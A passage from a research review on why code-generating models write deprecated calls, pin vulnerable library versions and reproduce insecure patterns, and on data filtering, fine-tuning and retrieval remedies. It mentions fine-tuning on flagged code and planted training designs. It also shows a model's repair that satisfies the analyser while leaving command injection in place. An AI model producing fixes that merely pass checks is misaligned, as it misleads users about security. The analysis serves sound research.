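| CodeGen 6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Later papers usually repeat the overall rates of 25% to 38%, but these depend heavily on the mix of prompts. About a third of the prompts came from outdated code, and GPT-3.5's overall rate was 37.4%. That rate would have been about 49% if half the prompts had come from outdated code, and 17.8% if all had come from up-to-date code, so no single number describes how often the model uses deprecated functions in general.

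In the first two columns, the models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time after outdated code, but only 9% to 18% of the time after up-to-date code. The surrounding code often contains clues to its age. In one example from the study, a line checks that PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0, which makes `torch.linalg.lstsq` the natural choice a few lines later. However, the prompts came from public repositories, so a model may sometimes have reproduced the original next line from memory instead of inferring it from the context.

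A deprecated call that follows outdated code isn't always a mistake, either. If a project is tied to PyTorch 1.2, its developers need `torch.lstsq`, and a call to the newer name would crash. The researchers didn't account for which version each project used, so the rate includes such calls along with real errors.

These models all date from early 2024 or before and are several generations old. A more recent test, *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), scores the same programs twice, once accepting deprecated functions that still work (the lenient rule) and once rejecting them (the strict rule). When the task was to move existing code to another library version, the method with the highest strict score succeeded 80.49% of the time under the lenient rule and 50.00% under the strict one, so about 38% of its working solutions relied on a deprecated function. That is close to GPT-3.5's rate,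 but the tests are too different to show that models haven't improved. The newer test deliberately uses tasks in which both the deprecated function and a current alternative work.

### Writing code for a stated version

Telling a model which library version the user has would make clear which function is right. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models use that information. It contains 328 Python problems about changes in 26 libraries, with versions released between 2014 and 2023. Each prompt describes the task and gives the exact library version. The researchers run the model's code with that version installed and check it with hidden tests.

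One problem requires a violin plot, a type of chart, made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which seaborn had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and the code failed the hidden test. In that version, `bw` was deprecated but still worked, so some programs that failed the benchmark would have run with a warning. Other failures may be ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to versions.

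The leading models of the time solved about half of the problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0%, GPT-4o 49.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8% and GPT-4.1 48.5%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the differences are too small to rank these five models.

In most of these failures, the models had trouble keeping several versions of a library apart and using the one named in the prompt. Training cutoffs don't explain most of the failures, because Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions old enough for most of the models to have seen them in training.

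Much of the necessary knowledge seems to have been in the models already. When a program failed, the researchers showed the model the error from a separate, visible test and let it try again. Scores on the hidden tests rose by 11 to 34 points, and GPT-4.1 mini went from 44.2% to 68.0%. The visible test probably gave more specific help than a user would, but agents that could run their own code also did much better than agents that could only look things up.

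The 48% to 51% is a result from early 2025, and newer scores on this benchmark are hard to find. Many coding tools now run the programs they write and respond to the errors, which should help with removed functions. It would help less with deprecated functions, because they still work and running the program is unlikely to prompt the tool to replace them.

### Working code that installs a vulnerable library

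In the cases so far, the model was given a library version and had to write code for it, but models also choose versions themselves. A Python project usually has a requirements file, which lists its dependencies (the libraries it needs), sometimes with exact versions. If the file contains `cryptography==41.0.3`, Python's installer will fetch that version of the `cryptography` library even when newer ones exist. The program may work, but version 41.0.3 has seven known vulnerabilities. A static analyser that checks only the generated code would miss these because they are in the library.

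In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models specify library versions with known vulnerabilities. They gave ten models 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow since 2020, covering 267 libraries. They included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the results are probably worse than for Python libraries in general. One prompt asked the model to write a version number in a comment beside each imported library, and another asked for a requirements file. The researchers looked up every version in a public vulnerability database. The table shows five of the ten models.

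| Model | Library uses with a version, comments | Tasks with a known vulnerability, comments | Library uses with a version, requirements file | Tasks with a known vulnerability, requirements file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 46.2% | 6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 50.5% | 15% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 50.7% | 8% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62% | 51.7% | 43% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94% | 50.4% | 40% | 36.9% |

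Across the ten models, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks had at least one vulnerable library version when the prompt asked for comments. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. But a known vulnerability in a library doesn't mean attackers can exploit the program, which may never use the affected part.

Only some of these vulnerabilities are in versions that the models specified, although the paper describes them all that way. When a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted that release's vulnerabilities too. In its requirements files, GPT-5.4 gave versions for about 176 library uses, but the study counts about 590 vulnerable uses, so most of those must come from the assumed releases.

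The same assumption probably explains why the paper lists version 6.0.1 of Django, a tool for building websites, as the vulnerable version that the models chose most often, 400 times across all ten. The Django 6.0 series came out in December 2025, months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the paper reports that GPT-5.4 never named a version newer than its cutoff. So at least some of those 400 must have come from the researchers' fallback, not the models.

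The problem remains in the models that nearly always named a version. GPT-5.4 named one in the comments for 95% of library uses, and 46.2% of its tasks had a known vulnerability. The figure was 28.1% for its requirements files, where most libraries got the newest release. Naming older versions therefore seems to have added about 18 percentage points, although the programs in the two conditions weren't identical.

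The leading commercial models may cause less harm than the comment results suggest. A comment doesn't install anything unless somebody acts on it. In requirements files, which do control installation, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini usually left the version out. The user then usually gets a recent release, but the program may break later when that library changes.

Newer models didn't clearly do better. Qwen3.5's stated cutoff is 13 months later than Qwen3's, but the share of tasks with a vulnerability was almost the same for both models. The median release date of the library versions Qwen3.5 named was June 2023, only three months later than Qwen3's median of March 2023. The newest model in the study came out in March 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or other recent models.

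Asking the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities changed little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, with 54.8% of tasks affected. Giving them a list of safer versions reduced the share of affected tasks to between 11% and 28% across all ten models. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training cutoffs, so the training data could have included reports of them. The models apparently didn't learn to associate those reports with the version numbers they wrote.

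Old library versions can also stop a program from installing. Wang, Wu and colleagues repeated their compatibility checks on a standard set of programming tasks with several Python versions. When they used the library versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 named in comments, the libraries installed and the code passed an automatic check for 90.8% of the tasks on Python 3.10, but only 34.2% on Python 3.12. A large part of the drop came from old packages that still needed `distutils`.

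Generated code can also contain outdated addresses that an attacker may be able to take over. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes how this can happen when the owner of an online component renames the account that hosts it. The hosting site redirects the old address to the new one, so old code keeps working, but the old account name becomes available again. An attacker who registers that name may gain control of the old address. Anyone who then runs newly generated code with that address would download the attacker's version.

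### The link to training data

All of these researchers blame training data, at least in part, but none tested that explanation by changing the data. Wang, Huang and colleagues used code from public repositories as a stand-in for the models' training data. If models simply followed how often each call appears in that data, they would use deprecated functions most for the libraries where deprecated calls are most common. The first column of figures below comes from the study's counts.

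| Library | Deprecated share of the code found | Deprecated-use rate, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |

The two columns roughly agree, with SciPy and scikit-learn as clear exceptions. This agreement is weak evidence about training, because the prompts came from the same code. A library with more outdated code in the collection also had more outdated prompts, which would raise its rate regardless of what the models had learned.

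Wang and colleagues suggest that the similarity of the old and new code matters too. In version 1.9.0, PyTorch's maintainers moved many functions to `torch.linalg` without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code gives a model few clues about which name to write. Similarity explains scikit-learn's low rate better than frequency does, since its old and new functions appear in quite different code, but it doesn't explain why seaborn had rates of up to 60% with the least similar code of the eight libraries.

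A direct test was possible for one of the seven models, StarCoder2, because its developers published its training data, The Stack v2. Researchers could count the deprecated and replacement calls in that data and compare the counts for each pair with the model's choices. Wang and colleagues tested StarCoder2 but didn't make this comparison.

The evidence on cutoffs is also indirect. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, studied three small open models with cutoffs of February 2023 (DeepSeek-Coder), September 2023 (StarCoder2) and February 2024 (Qwen2.5-Coder). They used further training, known as unlearning, to try to stop each model from using deprecated functions. Functions deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to remove, as one would expect if its training data included the old function constantly and the replacement rarely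 or never. But the experiment did not measure how often each model used deprecated functions before unlearning.

In the library-version study, the median version that each model named was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff, so a late cutoff doesn't guarantee recent versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues think this is because a version that has been out for years appears in far more documentation and dependency files than a new one. The models often chose the same version, which supports this explanation. When they gave a version for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the library has had more than 50 releases.

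The exact lags are less reliable because the researchers got the cutoffs for six of the ten models by asking the models. Six models also named NumPy 2.2.5, which was released in April 2025, after their stated cutoffs. The researchers think the models predicted the next version number. But four of those six cutoffs came from the models' own answers, so they may have been earlier than the real ones.

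The questions may have led the models to use old library versions. Three-quarters of the questions dated from 2020 to 2022, and many Stack Overflow questions include the asker's code. Outdated prompts had a strong effect in the earlier study, so a question full of 2020 code probably influenced which version a model used. A simple test would be to rewrite the old questions with current code and see whether the version numbers change.

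None of these studies separates forum posts from repositories as a source of outdated code. Wang, Huang and colleagues searched only repositories. Wang, Wu and colleagues took their questions from Stack Overflow, but the models may have learned their answers elsewhere. Exact version numbers seem more likely to come from the dependency files in repositories, since forum answers often don't mention a version. Old function calls are common in both. The Stack v2 keeps its Stack Overflow text separate from its repository code, so researchers could train two small models on it, one with the forum text and one without. They could then compare how often each model uses deprecated functions on the same prompts.

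## What happens when insecure code is removed from the training data

The most direct way to find out whether insecure training code causes insecure output is to remove that code, retrain the model and compare the results. Few researchers have done this. He and colleagues review ten papers on vulnerable training code, but the only training experiment they describe from those papers is the one with planted chip designs. The most informative experiment on ordinary code isn't among the ten; they list it under correctness and cite its result on syntax errors.

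### Fine-tuning with and without flagged functions

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran that experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which its developers had already pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They took Python functions from the first version of The Stack and kept those with a written description of at least ten words. They prompted the model with each function's description and first line, and it had to write the rest. The training set had 4,413,130 functions, and the test set had another 551,641.

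The researchers checked the training set with Semgrep, using 686 rules. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84%). The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the full set and another on the 4,156,154 functions left after removing both groups. Each model then wrote all the functions in the test set, and Semgrep checked the results. The researchers also tested the model without fine-tuning.

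| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Outputs with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Issues of all kinds | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues (calculated from published shares) | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Problems solved on HumanEval, a standard coding test | 39% | 51% | 50% |

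Cleaning the data reduced the number of flagged outputs from about 32,300 to 11,900. The two fine-tuned models did about equally well on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it could miss a loss of a few percentage points, but there is no sign of a large one.

The paper describes the odds of a flagged function as six times higher without cleaning. That ratio (6.37) is based only on prompts where Semgrep flagged one model's function and not the other's. It implies about 24,100 prompts where Semgrep flagged only the function from the model trained without cleaning, and about 3,800 where it flagged only the function from the model trained with cleaning. Across all outputs, the odds of a flagged function fell by a factor of about 2.8 with cleaning.

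This is good evidence that the change in data caused the drop, because both models started with the same parameters and the researchers changed little else. However, they trained each model only once. They also kept the saved version of each model with the lowest loss on a separate set of functions, which came about 80% of the way through training for the first model and at the end for the second. Neither limitation seems likely to explain a drop of nearly two-thirds.

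### How much of the drop concerns security

Only 20% of the flagged functions in the training data had a security issue, although 582 of the 686 rules are about security. More than half of the issues were departures from good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding.

Security issues in the generated code fell by 45%, less than the main result of a 69% drop in issues of all kinds. There was about one security issue for every 110 functions before the cleaning and one for every 200 after it. The experiment provides almost no evidence about outdated code, because the category that includes deprecated libraries had only about 37 issues in the first model's output and 18 in the second's.

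The model's code had about as many security issues before fine-tuning as after fine-tuning on the full dataset, though the comparison is rough because the original model wrote so many functions with syntax errors. Fine-tuning on clean code therefore seems to have partly overridden patterns learned in pretraining. Since the clean data contained no flagged functions, the 2,760 security issues that remained must have come from pretraining, from flawed training functions that Semgrep had missed, or from the model's own mistakes.

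A more serious concern is that Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the output. A model that had learned to avoid the patterns in Semgrep's rules would score better even if it wrote the same flaws in other ways. They checked 400 of Semgrep's alarms by hand and judged 97.75% correct, so false alarms don't explain the result, but they report no similar check for flaws that Semgrep missed.

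Their own example shows how the count can improve without much gain in security. The prompt asks for a column of hashed vehicle listing IDs. The first model used MD5, an old hash function, and the second used the newer SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 because an attacker can construct two different inputs with the same hash. This weakness is serious for digital signatures but hardly matters for labelling cars in a table.

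*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives a broader reason for caution. It reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and retested some of the techniques against a simple alternative, in which the model writes several answers and a program picks the best one. Fine-tuning beat this alternative only on the number of issues reported by the analysers involved. Security techniques reduced the number of alarms far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. These results cover many techniques, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering training data.

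Grading the functions with CodeQL, or attacking a sample of them, would show how much of the 45% is real. This should be feasible, since each round of fine-tuning took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards.

Duplicate functions may also have exaggerated the effect. Improta and colleagues do not describe any step to prevent the same function from appearing in both the training and test sets. After fine-tuning, both models reproduced the original function exactly in about 11% of cases, up from 3%. Some of that increase may come from learning the dataset's uniform formatting, and some from memorisation. If a flawed test function had a copy in the training data, deleting that copy would stop the model from repeating the function without necessarily teaching it to avoid the flaw elsewhere.

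The experiment also can't separate forum code from other code. The researchers filtered functions from repositories, and some of those functions may have started as forum snippets. They did not change the pretraining data, which included text from Stack Exchange.

### A smaller experiment and an apparent exception

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a similar experiment on a much smaller scale. They took 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented code from GitHub, and removed the 6,965 (6%) that Bandit flagged. They then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, an older code model, one on the original set and one on the filtered set.

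Each model answered five prompts that invite a security flaw, such as a request to run a command. The researchers submitted every prompt three times, but the answers never varied, so the comparison consists of ten programs. For three of the prompts, neither model wrote anything usable. When asked for a function to encrypt text, both models repeated input checks dozens of times and never encrypted anything. Both models used a safe format for loading saved data from a file.

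The two models differed only on the request to look up a user in a database. The model trained on all the data inserted the username into the SQL query, while the other used safe placeholders. However, the safer query repeated the same conditions many times, and its function would report that a user existed whenever the query ran without an error. The difference is in the expected direction, but a single pair of broken programs is very weak evidence, and Xia and Alalfi also call their evidence weak.

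An exploratory test in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers scanned 6 million files from The Stack with CodeQL and fine-tuned models to write the functions it had flagged. They then asked the original and fine-tuned models to fill in missing functions. They write that the training did not significantly raise the rate of some dangerous flaws, including command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, but their figures don't support this claim.

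| Flaw | Original model | After training on flagged code |
|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | no result |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.2% | no result |

The rate rose at least fourfold for every flaw with a result, including cross-site scripting. The researchers couldn't train a model for command injection because they had found too few vulnerable files. That missing result doesn't show that training has no effect, so the test is better evidence for a causal link than against one.

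This evidence is still rough. Tran and colleagues describe the test programs as secure in one place and vulnerable in another. Training only on flawed examples is also an extreme treatment, since a normal corpus contains a mixture. Cotroneo and colleagues, whose work Improta and colleagues cite, fine-tuned models on sets of fewer than 700 functions, varying the share of vulnerable examples. They found that vulnerable output increased with that share.

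### How good a filter has to be

In the earlier example of 1,000 database files, 900 had an insecure query and 100 had a safe one. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the insecure files and keeps all the safe ones. That leaves 90 insecure files out of 190, so a model that reproduces the proportions in its data would still write the insecure query 47% of the time. Removing 99% would lower this to 8%. The table also shows the effect of repairing the same files instead of deleting them.

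| Share of insecure files that the filter catches | Insecure share after deleting them | Insecure share after repairing them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 79% | 65% | 19% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

A model that always chooses the most likely token would keep writing the insecure query until the filter had deleted more than 800 of the 900 insecure files, or about 89%. Filtering works much better on a flaw that is already uncommon. If only 100 of the 1,000 files were insecure, removing 90% of them would leave about 1% of the remaining files insecure.

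The 79% in the table is the share of insecure code that CyberSecEval's analyser caught in a manual check. Filtering at that rate would leave 189 insecure files beside the 100 safe ones. An analyser tends to miss the same kinds of code every time, such as a query that is built in one function and run in another. If all 189 files are of a kind that the analyser can't recognise, it would have flagged 71% of the model's queries before the filtering and none afterward, while the true insecure share would have fallen only from 90% to 65%. This is an extreme case, but it shows how far the result could mislead researchers who use the same analyser to filter the training data and to test the model.

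False alarms reduce the benefit further because they remove safe examples. Let r be the share of insecure files that the filter removes and f the share of safe files that it removes by mistake. The odds of insecure code start at 900 to 100, or 9, so after filtering they are:

```
odds = 9 × (1 − r) / (1 − f)
```

In a dataset where 90% of the files are insecure, a filter that removes 90% of the insecure files and 20% of the safe ones lowers the insecure share to about 53%. A filter that removed both kinds at the same rate would shrink the dataset without changing the share of insecure files.

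The choice of rules matters at least as much as their accuracy. Improta and colleagues report that Siddiq and colleagues ran the analyser Pylint on three smaller Python datasets and found at least one problem in 39% to 97% of the functions. The most common problems were bad indentation and long lines, so deleting every flagged function would have removed much of the data with little benefit to security.

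### What a model might lose

Filtering can leave a model with too few examples of a task. In the 90% case above, the filter deletes 810 of the 1,000 database files, along with any useful code around the queries. Improta and colleagues removed only 5.8% of their functions, so they had less reason to expect a loss. But HumanEval consists of short, self-contained problems, so a model could get worse at writing database or network code without scoring lower on it. CleanTest, a filter for Java tests described by He and colleagues, improved most of the measured results but reduced successful compilation by 10.61% for StarCoder.

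A model trained on little vulnerable code may also be worse at recognising it, which would matter to a programmer who pastes in a forum answer and hopes for a warning. Neither Improta and colleagues nor Xia and Alalfi tested whether filtering made their models worse at finding flaws.

In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how well 20 models identify vulnerable code with how well they avoid writing it. They concluded that most of the models identify it well but still tend to write it. If so, the ability to recognize a flaw does little to stop a model from writing it, and filtering insecure code out of the training data might make a model worse at identifying vulnerabilities even if it writes safer code.

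However, the scores for recognising flaws are less impressive than they look, because apparently 477 of the 531 programs in the test were vulnerable. A model that labelled every program vulnerable would get 94.64 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B both scored exactly 94.64, and GPT-4o scored 94.62. These models may have had almost no ability to tell safe programs from vulnerable ones. A useful test of how filtering affects this skill would need far more safe programs.

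### Repairing and labelling flawed examples

Repairing a flawed example changes the proportions faster than deleting it because repair also adds a safe example. In the database case, repairing about 44% of the insecure files would make safe and insecure files equally common, while deletion would have to remove 89%. Repair also keeps the surrounding code.

Repaired code is hard to get. Jahanshahi and Mockus proposed replacing old files with newer public versions, but this would help only where somebody has already fixed the flaw.

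*An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) tested a related approach by fine-tuning older models on C and C++ code from commits that fixed vulnerabilities. After training on individual repaired functions, CodeLlama wrote more secure code in 9 of the C scenarios and 10 of the C++ scenarios, which covered 11 types of flaw. In some scenarios, the fine-tuned models also produced more invalid code. This is only indirect evidence about replacing insecure training code, because the models had already learned from flawed code during pretraining.

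Collections of security fixes also need careful checking. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev got better security and correctness from a hand-checked set of fixes than from an unchecked set about 19 times as large, according to He and colleagues.

Another option is to keep the flawed examples and label them. Each training file would carry a tag such as "secure" or "insecure", and the coding tool would later add the "secure" tag to every request. The model could then learn to recognize flaws without reproducing them by default.

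Labelling still depends on finding the flaws. If an analyser catches 79% of the insecure files, the files tagged "secure" would be the same 189 insecure and 100 safe ones that deletion would leave. A model that followed the tag perfectly would still write the insecure query 65% of the time. If the tool omitted the tag, the rate could go back to 90%. Unlike deletion, labelling keeps the rest of the code and the examples of flaws in the training data, but neither of the two filtering experiments compared labelling with deletion.

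### The missing test at full scale

Both filtering experiments changed only the fine-tuning data. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* attributes the insecurity of code models mainly to pretraining and recommends auditing and cleaning the corpus. That is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have compared the security of code written by a model pretrained with insecure code and a model pretrained without it.

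The closest test measured the correctness of a model's code rather than its security. In work described by He and colleagues, Fujii and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model on 50 billion tokens, keeping the model design, the amount of training and the rest of the data the same. When they removed code that failed to compile, the model wrote correct programs more often. This shows that a filter can have a measurable effect at a scale well beyond ordinary fine-tuning. But vulnerable code usually compiles, so it would pass this filter.

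Fujii and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the training code. This took 22% more computation than having a model score the code and then filtering it by score, and it produced larger gains on HumanEval and similar tests. But automatic renaming lowered the score on another coding test, MBPP, by about 10 points. Anyone repairing vulnerable code on this scale would also have to check that the rewritten programs still worked and had no new flaws.

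A security filter in pretraining could have a larger or smaller effect than the 45% drop after fine-tuning. Improta et al. had to work against patterns their model had already learned, which filtering from the start would avoid. But later fine-tuning on unfiltered code could bring the flaws back. The benefit might also depend on how long the model trains. He et al. cite a filter for long files that improved results on short tasks when computing power was limited, but lost its advantage with more training.

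## Correcting a model after training and supplying current guidance

Filtering a training corpus does not change a model that is already trained. Its maker can still train it further on better examples or alter particular facts it has learned. Users can add guidance to the prompt, or check the code the model writes and send it back for correction. All of these methods are much cheaper than pretraining a new model, and those that work through the prompt also work on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

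### Fine-tuning on secure code

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use parameter-efficient methods, which freeze the original parameters and train a small set of new ones. The best known, LoRA, adds a correction to some of the model's tables of parameters. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction might be the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. Prompt-tuning changes even less. It puts a short run of learned numbers in front of every prompt, and the model processes them as if they were extra words.

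In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven such methods on eight open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They trained the models on 140,668 Python snippets that had passed three static analysers, some after repairs. Each model then wrote 486 programs, one for each of 81 security-sensitive tasks at each of six temperatures. A program counted as a success if it compiled and the analysers found nothing wrong with it.

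Prompt-tuning did best on seven of the eight models. The success rate of CodeGen2 16B, the largest model, rose from 67% to 81%. Prompt-tuning and a similar method, prefix-tuning, cut SQL injection and command injection by about 92% but barely reduced path traversal or hard-coded passwords. Lee and colleagues think this is because an injection flaw has a recognisable form, while the safety of a file path depends on the rest of the program. Prompt-tuning didn't make the models worse at ordinary programming, and their first-try scores on HumanEval rose by up to three points.

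The size of the security gain is uncertain. Averaged over the eight models, prompt-tuning improved the success rate by about 14 points in the main results but only about 8 points in the breakdown by temperature. The two figures should agree, because they supposedly cover the same programs. The researchers also used the same analysers to choose the training code and grade the output, as Improta and colleagues did in their filtering experiment.

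Temperature had a larger effect than any of the training methods. Without fine-tuning, CodeGen2 16B succeeded 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 80% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, six of the eight models did worse with prompt-tuning than with no tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that random choices let a model reach secure patterns that were rare in its training data. Alternatively, more random code may fail to do the task more often, which leaves an analyser less to flag. The researchers checked 200 high-temperature programs by hand and judged that 94.5% did what was intended. That is surprisingly high, because before fine-tuning these models solved only 10% to 35% of HumanEval's short problems on the first try.

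A more recent comparison, *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, also measured whether the code still worked. The researchers gave models ten partly written programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, each designed to elicit one type of flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B on just 54 secure examples per language.

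The researchers also tried three kinds of prompt. One contained an insecure program and an instruction not to write anything similar. Another listed precautions, such as validating all input. In the third, called meta prompting, the model wrote its own security instructions, which the researchers then added to the task. The table averages the published results for the four models they fine-tuned. Severity is the sum of the standard danger scores for all the weaknesses found.

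| Method | Drop in programs with a weakness | Drop in total severity | Functional tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 91% |
| Showing an insecure program | 12% | 22% | 88% |
| Listing precautions | 35% | 43% | 88% |
| Meta prompting | 45% | 59% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 80% | 85% |

The two methods that improved security most also broke the most code. In Go, fine-tuning reduced severity by 88%, its best result in any language, but the share of tests passed fell from 86% to 71%. In Java, however, that share rose from 90% to 94%. The results don't include the number of programs that were both secure and correct, so some of the apparent security gain could come from programs that no longer work.

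Another weakness of the fine-tuning result is that the training examples were secure completions of the same ten programs used in the test, with about five per program in each language. To check whether the models had learned anything more general, the researchers wrote three new programs prone to the same kinds of flaw as three of the originals. Much of the improvement carried over. GPT-4.1's severity score in Python fell by 83% on the new programs, compared with 74% on the originals, while DeepSeek's in Java fell by 61%, compared with 79%. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than specific answers, but it doesn't show that the benefit extends to flaws outside the training set.

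All the methods sometimes replaced one weakness with another. Fine-tuning introduced a new type of weakness in about 11% of the combinations of model, language and program, and the prompts did so in 20% to 23%. For instance, a model that tries to validate input may write an inefficient regular expression, and an attacker can then freeze the program by sending text that the expression takes a very long time to process. In JavaScript, showing the models an insecure program raised the average number of programs with a weakness.

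### Forum comments as a remedy

Warnings under a forum answer often go unread, and The Stack v2 omits them from its training text. *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) uses these warnings after a model has written code. It finds Stack Overflow answers that contain similar code and have comments about security, then prompts the model to reconsider what it wrote.

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn built the collection from a September 2024 copy of the forum, keeping answers with at least one comment containing a word such as "vulnerable", "deprecated" or "CVE". This gave them 43,338 answers for Python and 2,000 for C. The system compares code with code using BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the terms they share with the query. This suits the task because many flaws involve a particular library, and programs that use the same library share its function names. Searching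 with the user's original request would work less well, since someone who asks how to run a command seldom mentions security.

The system then sends the model its own code, the closest answers and all their comments, and the model can revise the code or leave it alone. In the comparison condition, the model got the same request to review its code for security flaws but no forum material. In another condition, it got the name and description of the type of flaw the code was supposed to have. Every condition used GPT-4o mini, and CodeQL checked the results. The table gives the number of flawed programs the model repaired, calculated from the published rates.

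| Test set | Request to review only | With the flaw described | With forum discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, Python | 26 of 53 (49%) | 32 of 53 (60%) | 38 of 53 (72%) |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 13 of 23 (57%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |
| LLMSecEval, C | 8 of 15 (53%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| LMSYS-Chat, Python | 90 of 240 (38%) | 152 of 240 (63%) | 232 of 240 (97%) |

The 240 programs in the last row come from real conversations with chatbots, which is partly why that result looks the most impressive. However, 188 of them have the same type of flaw, code injection, and many of these were web applications left in debugging mode. The model repaired all 188 with forum discussions and 68 without them. Among the other 52 programs, it repaired 44 with the discussions and 22 without, so the benefit isn't limited to code injection.

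The forum's advice may not be what helped. In one of the debugging cases, the retrieved comment recommended leaving the debugger on and called it "extremely useful", yet the model turned it off. In another case, the model fixed an XML-handling flaw that none of the comments mentioned. The forum text may sometimes help just by drawing the model's attention to the right line of code. To find out, the researchers would need to test the model with forum discussions of the same length that are unrelated to security.

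The leading example in the paper also shows how a repair can satisfy the analyser without making the program safe. The original program takes a command from a web request and runs it:

```python
subprocess.call(command, shell=True)
```

A forum comment warns against `shell=True`, because it lets an attacker chain several commands together. The revised program splits the text into separate words and runs it without the shell:

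```python
subprocess.call(shlex.split(command))
```

CodeQL no longer flags this code, but a visitor who sends `rm -r uploads` will still delete the `uploads` folder. The model made a much better repair in a similar case elsewhere in the paper, where it allowed only commands from a fixed list.

Forum comments go out of date, just as answers do. One comment recommended TLS 1.0, a version of the encryption protocol used by secure websites. That version is now considered insecure, but the revised program still allowed it. In the discussions of code that logs in to remote machines, no one mentioned that a program should check the remote machine's identity, and the model didn't add the check.

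Most of the test sets have no functional tests, so Mukherjee and Hellendoorn checked manually and found no sign that the model was simply deleting risky code. The system adds about 530 tokens to a request when it retrieves one discussion. Retrieving three worked better, but the results got slightly worse beyond five. The system needs no access to the model's parameters, and its operator can add new discussions at any time, as long as people keep writing them.

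### Replacing, editing and unlearning deprecated calls

The simplest remedy for deprecated functions is a list of old names and their replacements. Wang, Huang and colleagues, who measured how often models use deprecated functions, also built a tool, ReplaceAPI, that works this way. If a model writes `torch.lstsq(b, a)`, the tool finds the old name on its list, deletes it and everything after it, inserts `torch.linalg.lstsq` and has the model continue from there.

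The model has to write the rest because a new function may work differently. Here, the new function takes its two inputs in the opposite order, so changing only the name would break the call. The method also makes users wait longer. A coding assistant normally shows code as the model writes it, but here it must first wait for the tool to check the suggestion, and sometimes for the model to rewrite it.

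A list that gives one replacement for each deprecated function or field can't cover every case. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud, Che and Yang, 2026) examined 1,000 deprecated Android functions and fields. Only 58% had exactly one replacement, while 28% had several and 14% had none. Even when there is only one replacement, it can need different inputs or return a different kind of value.

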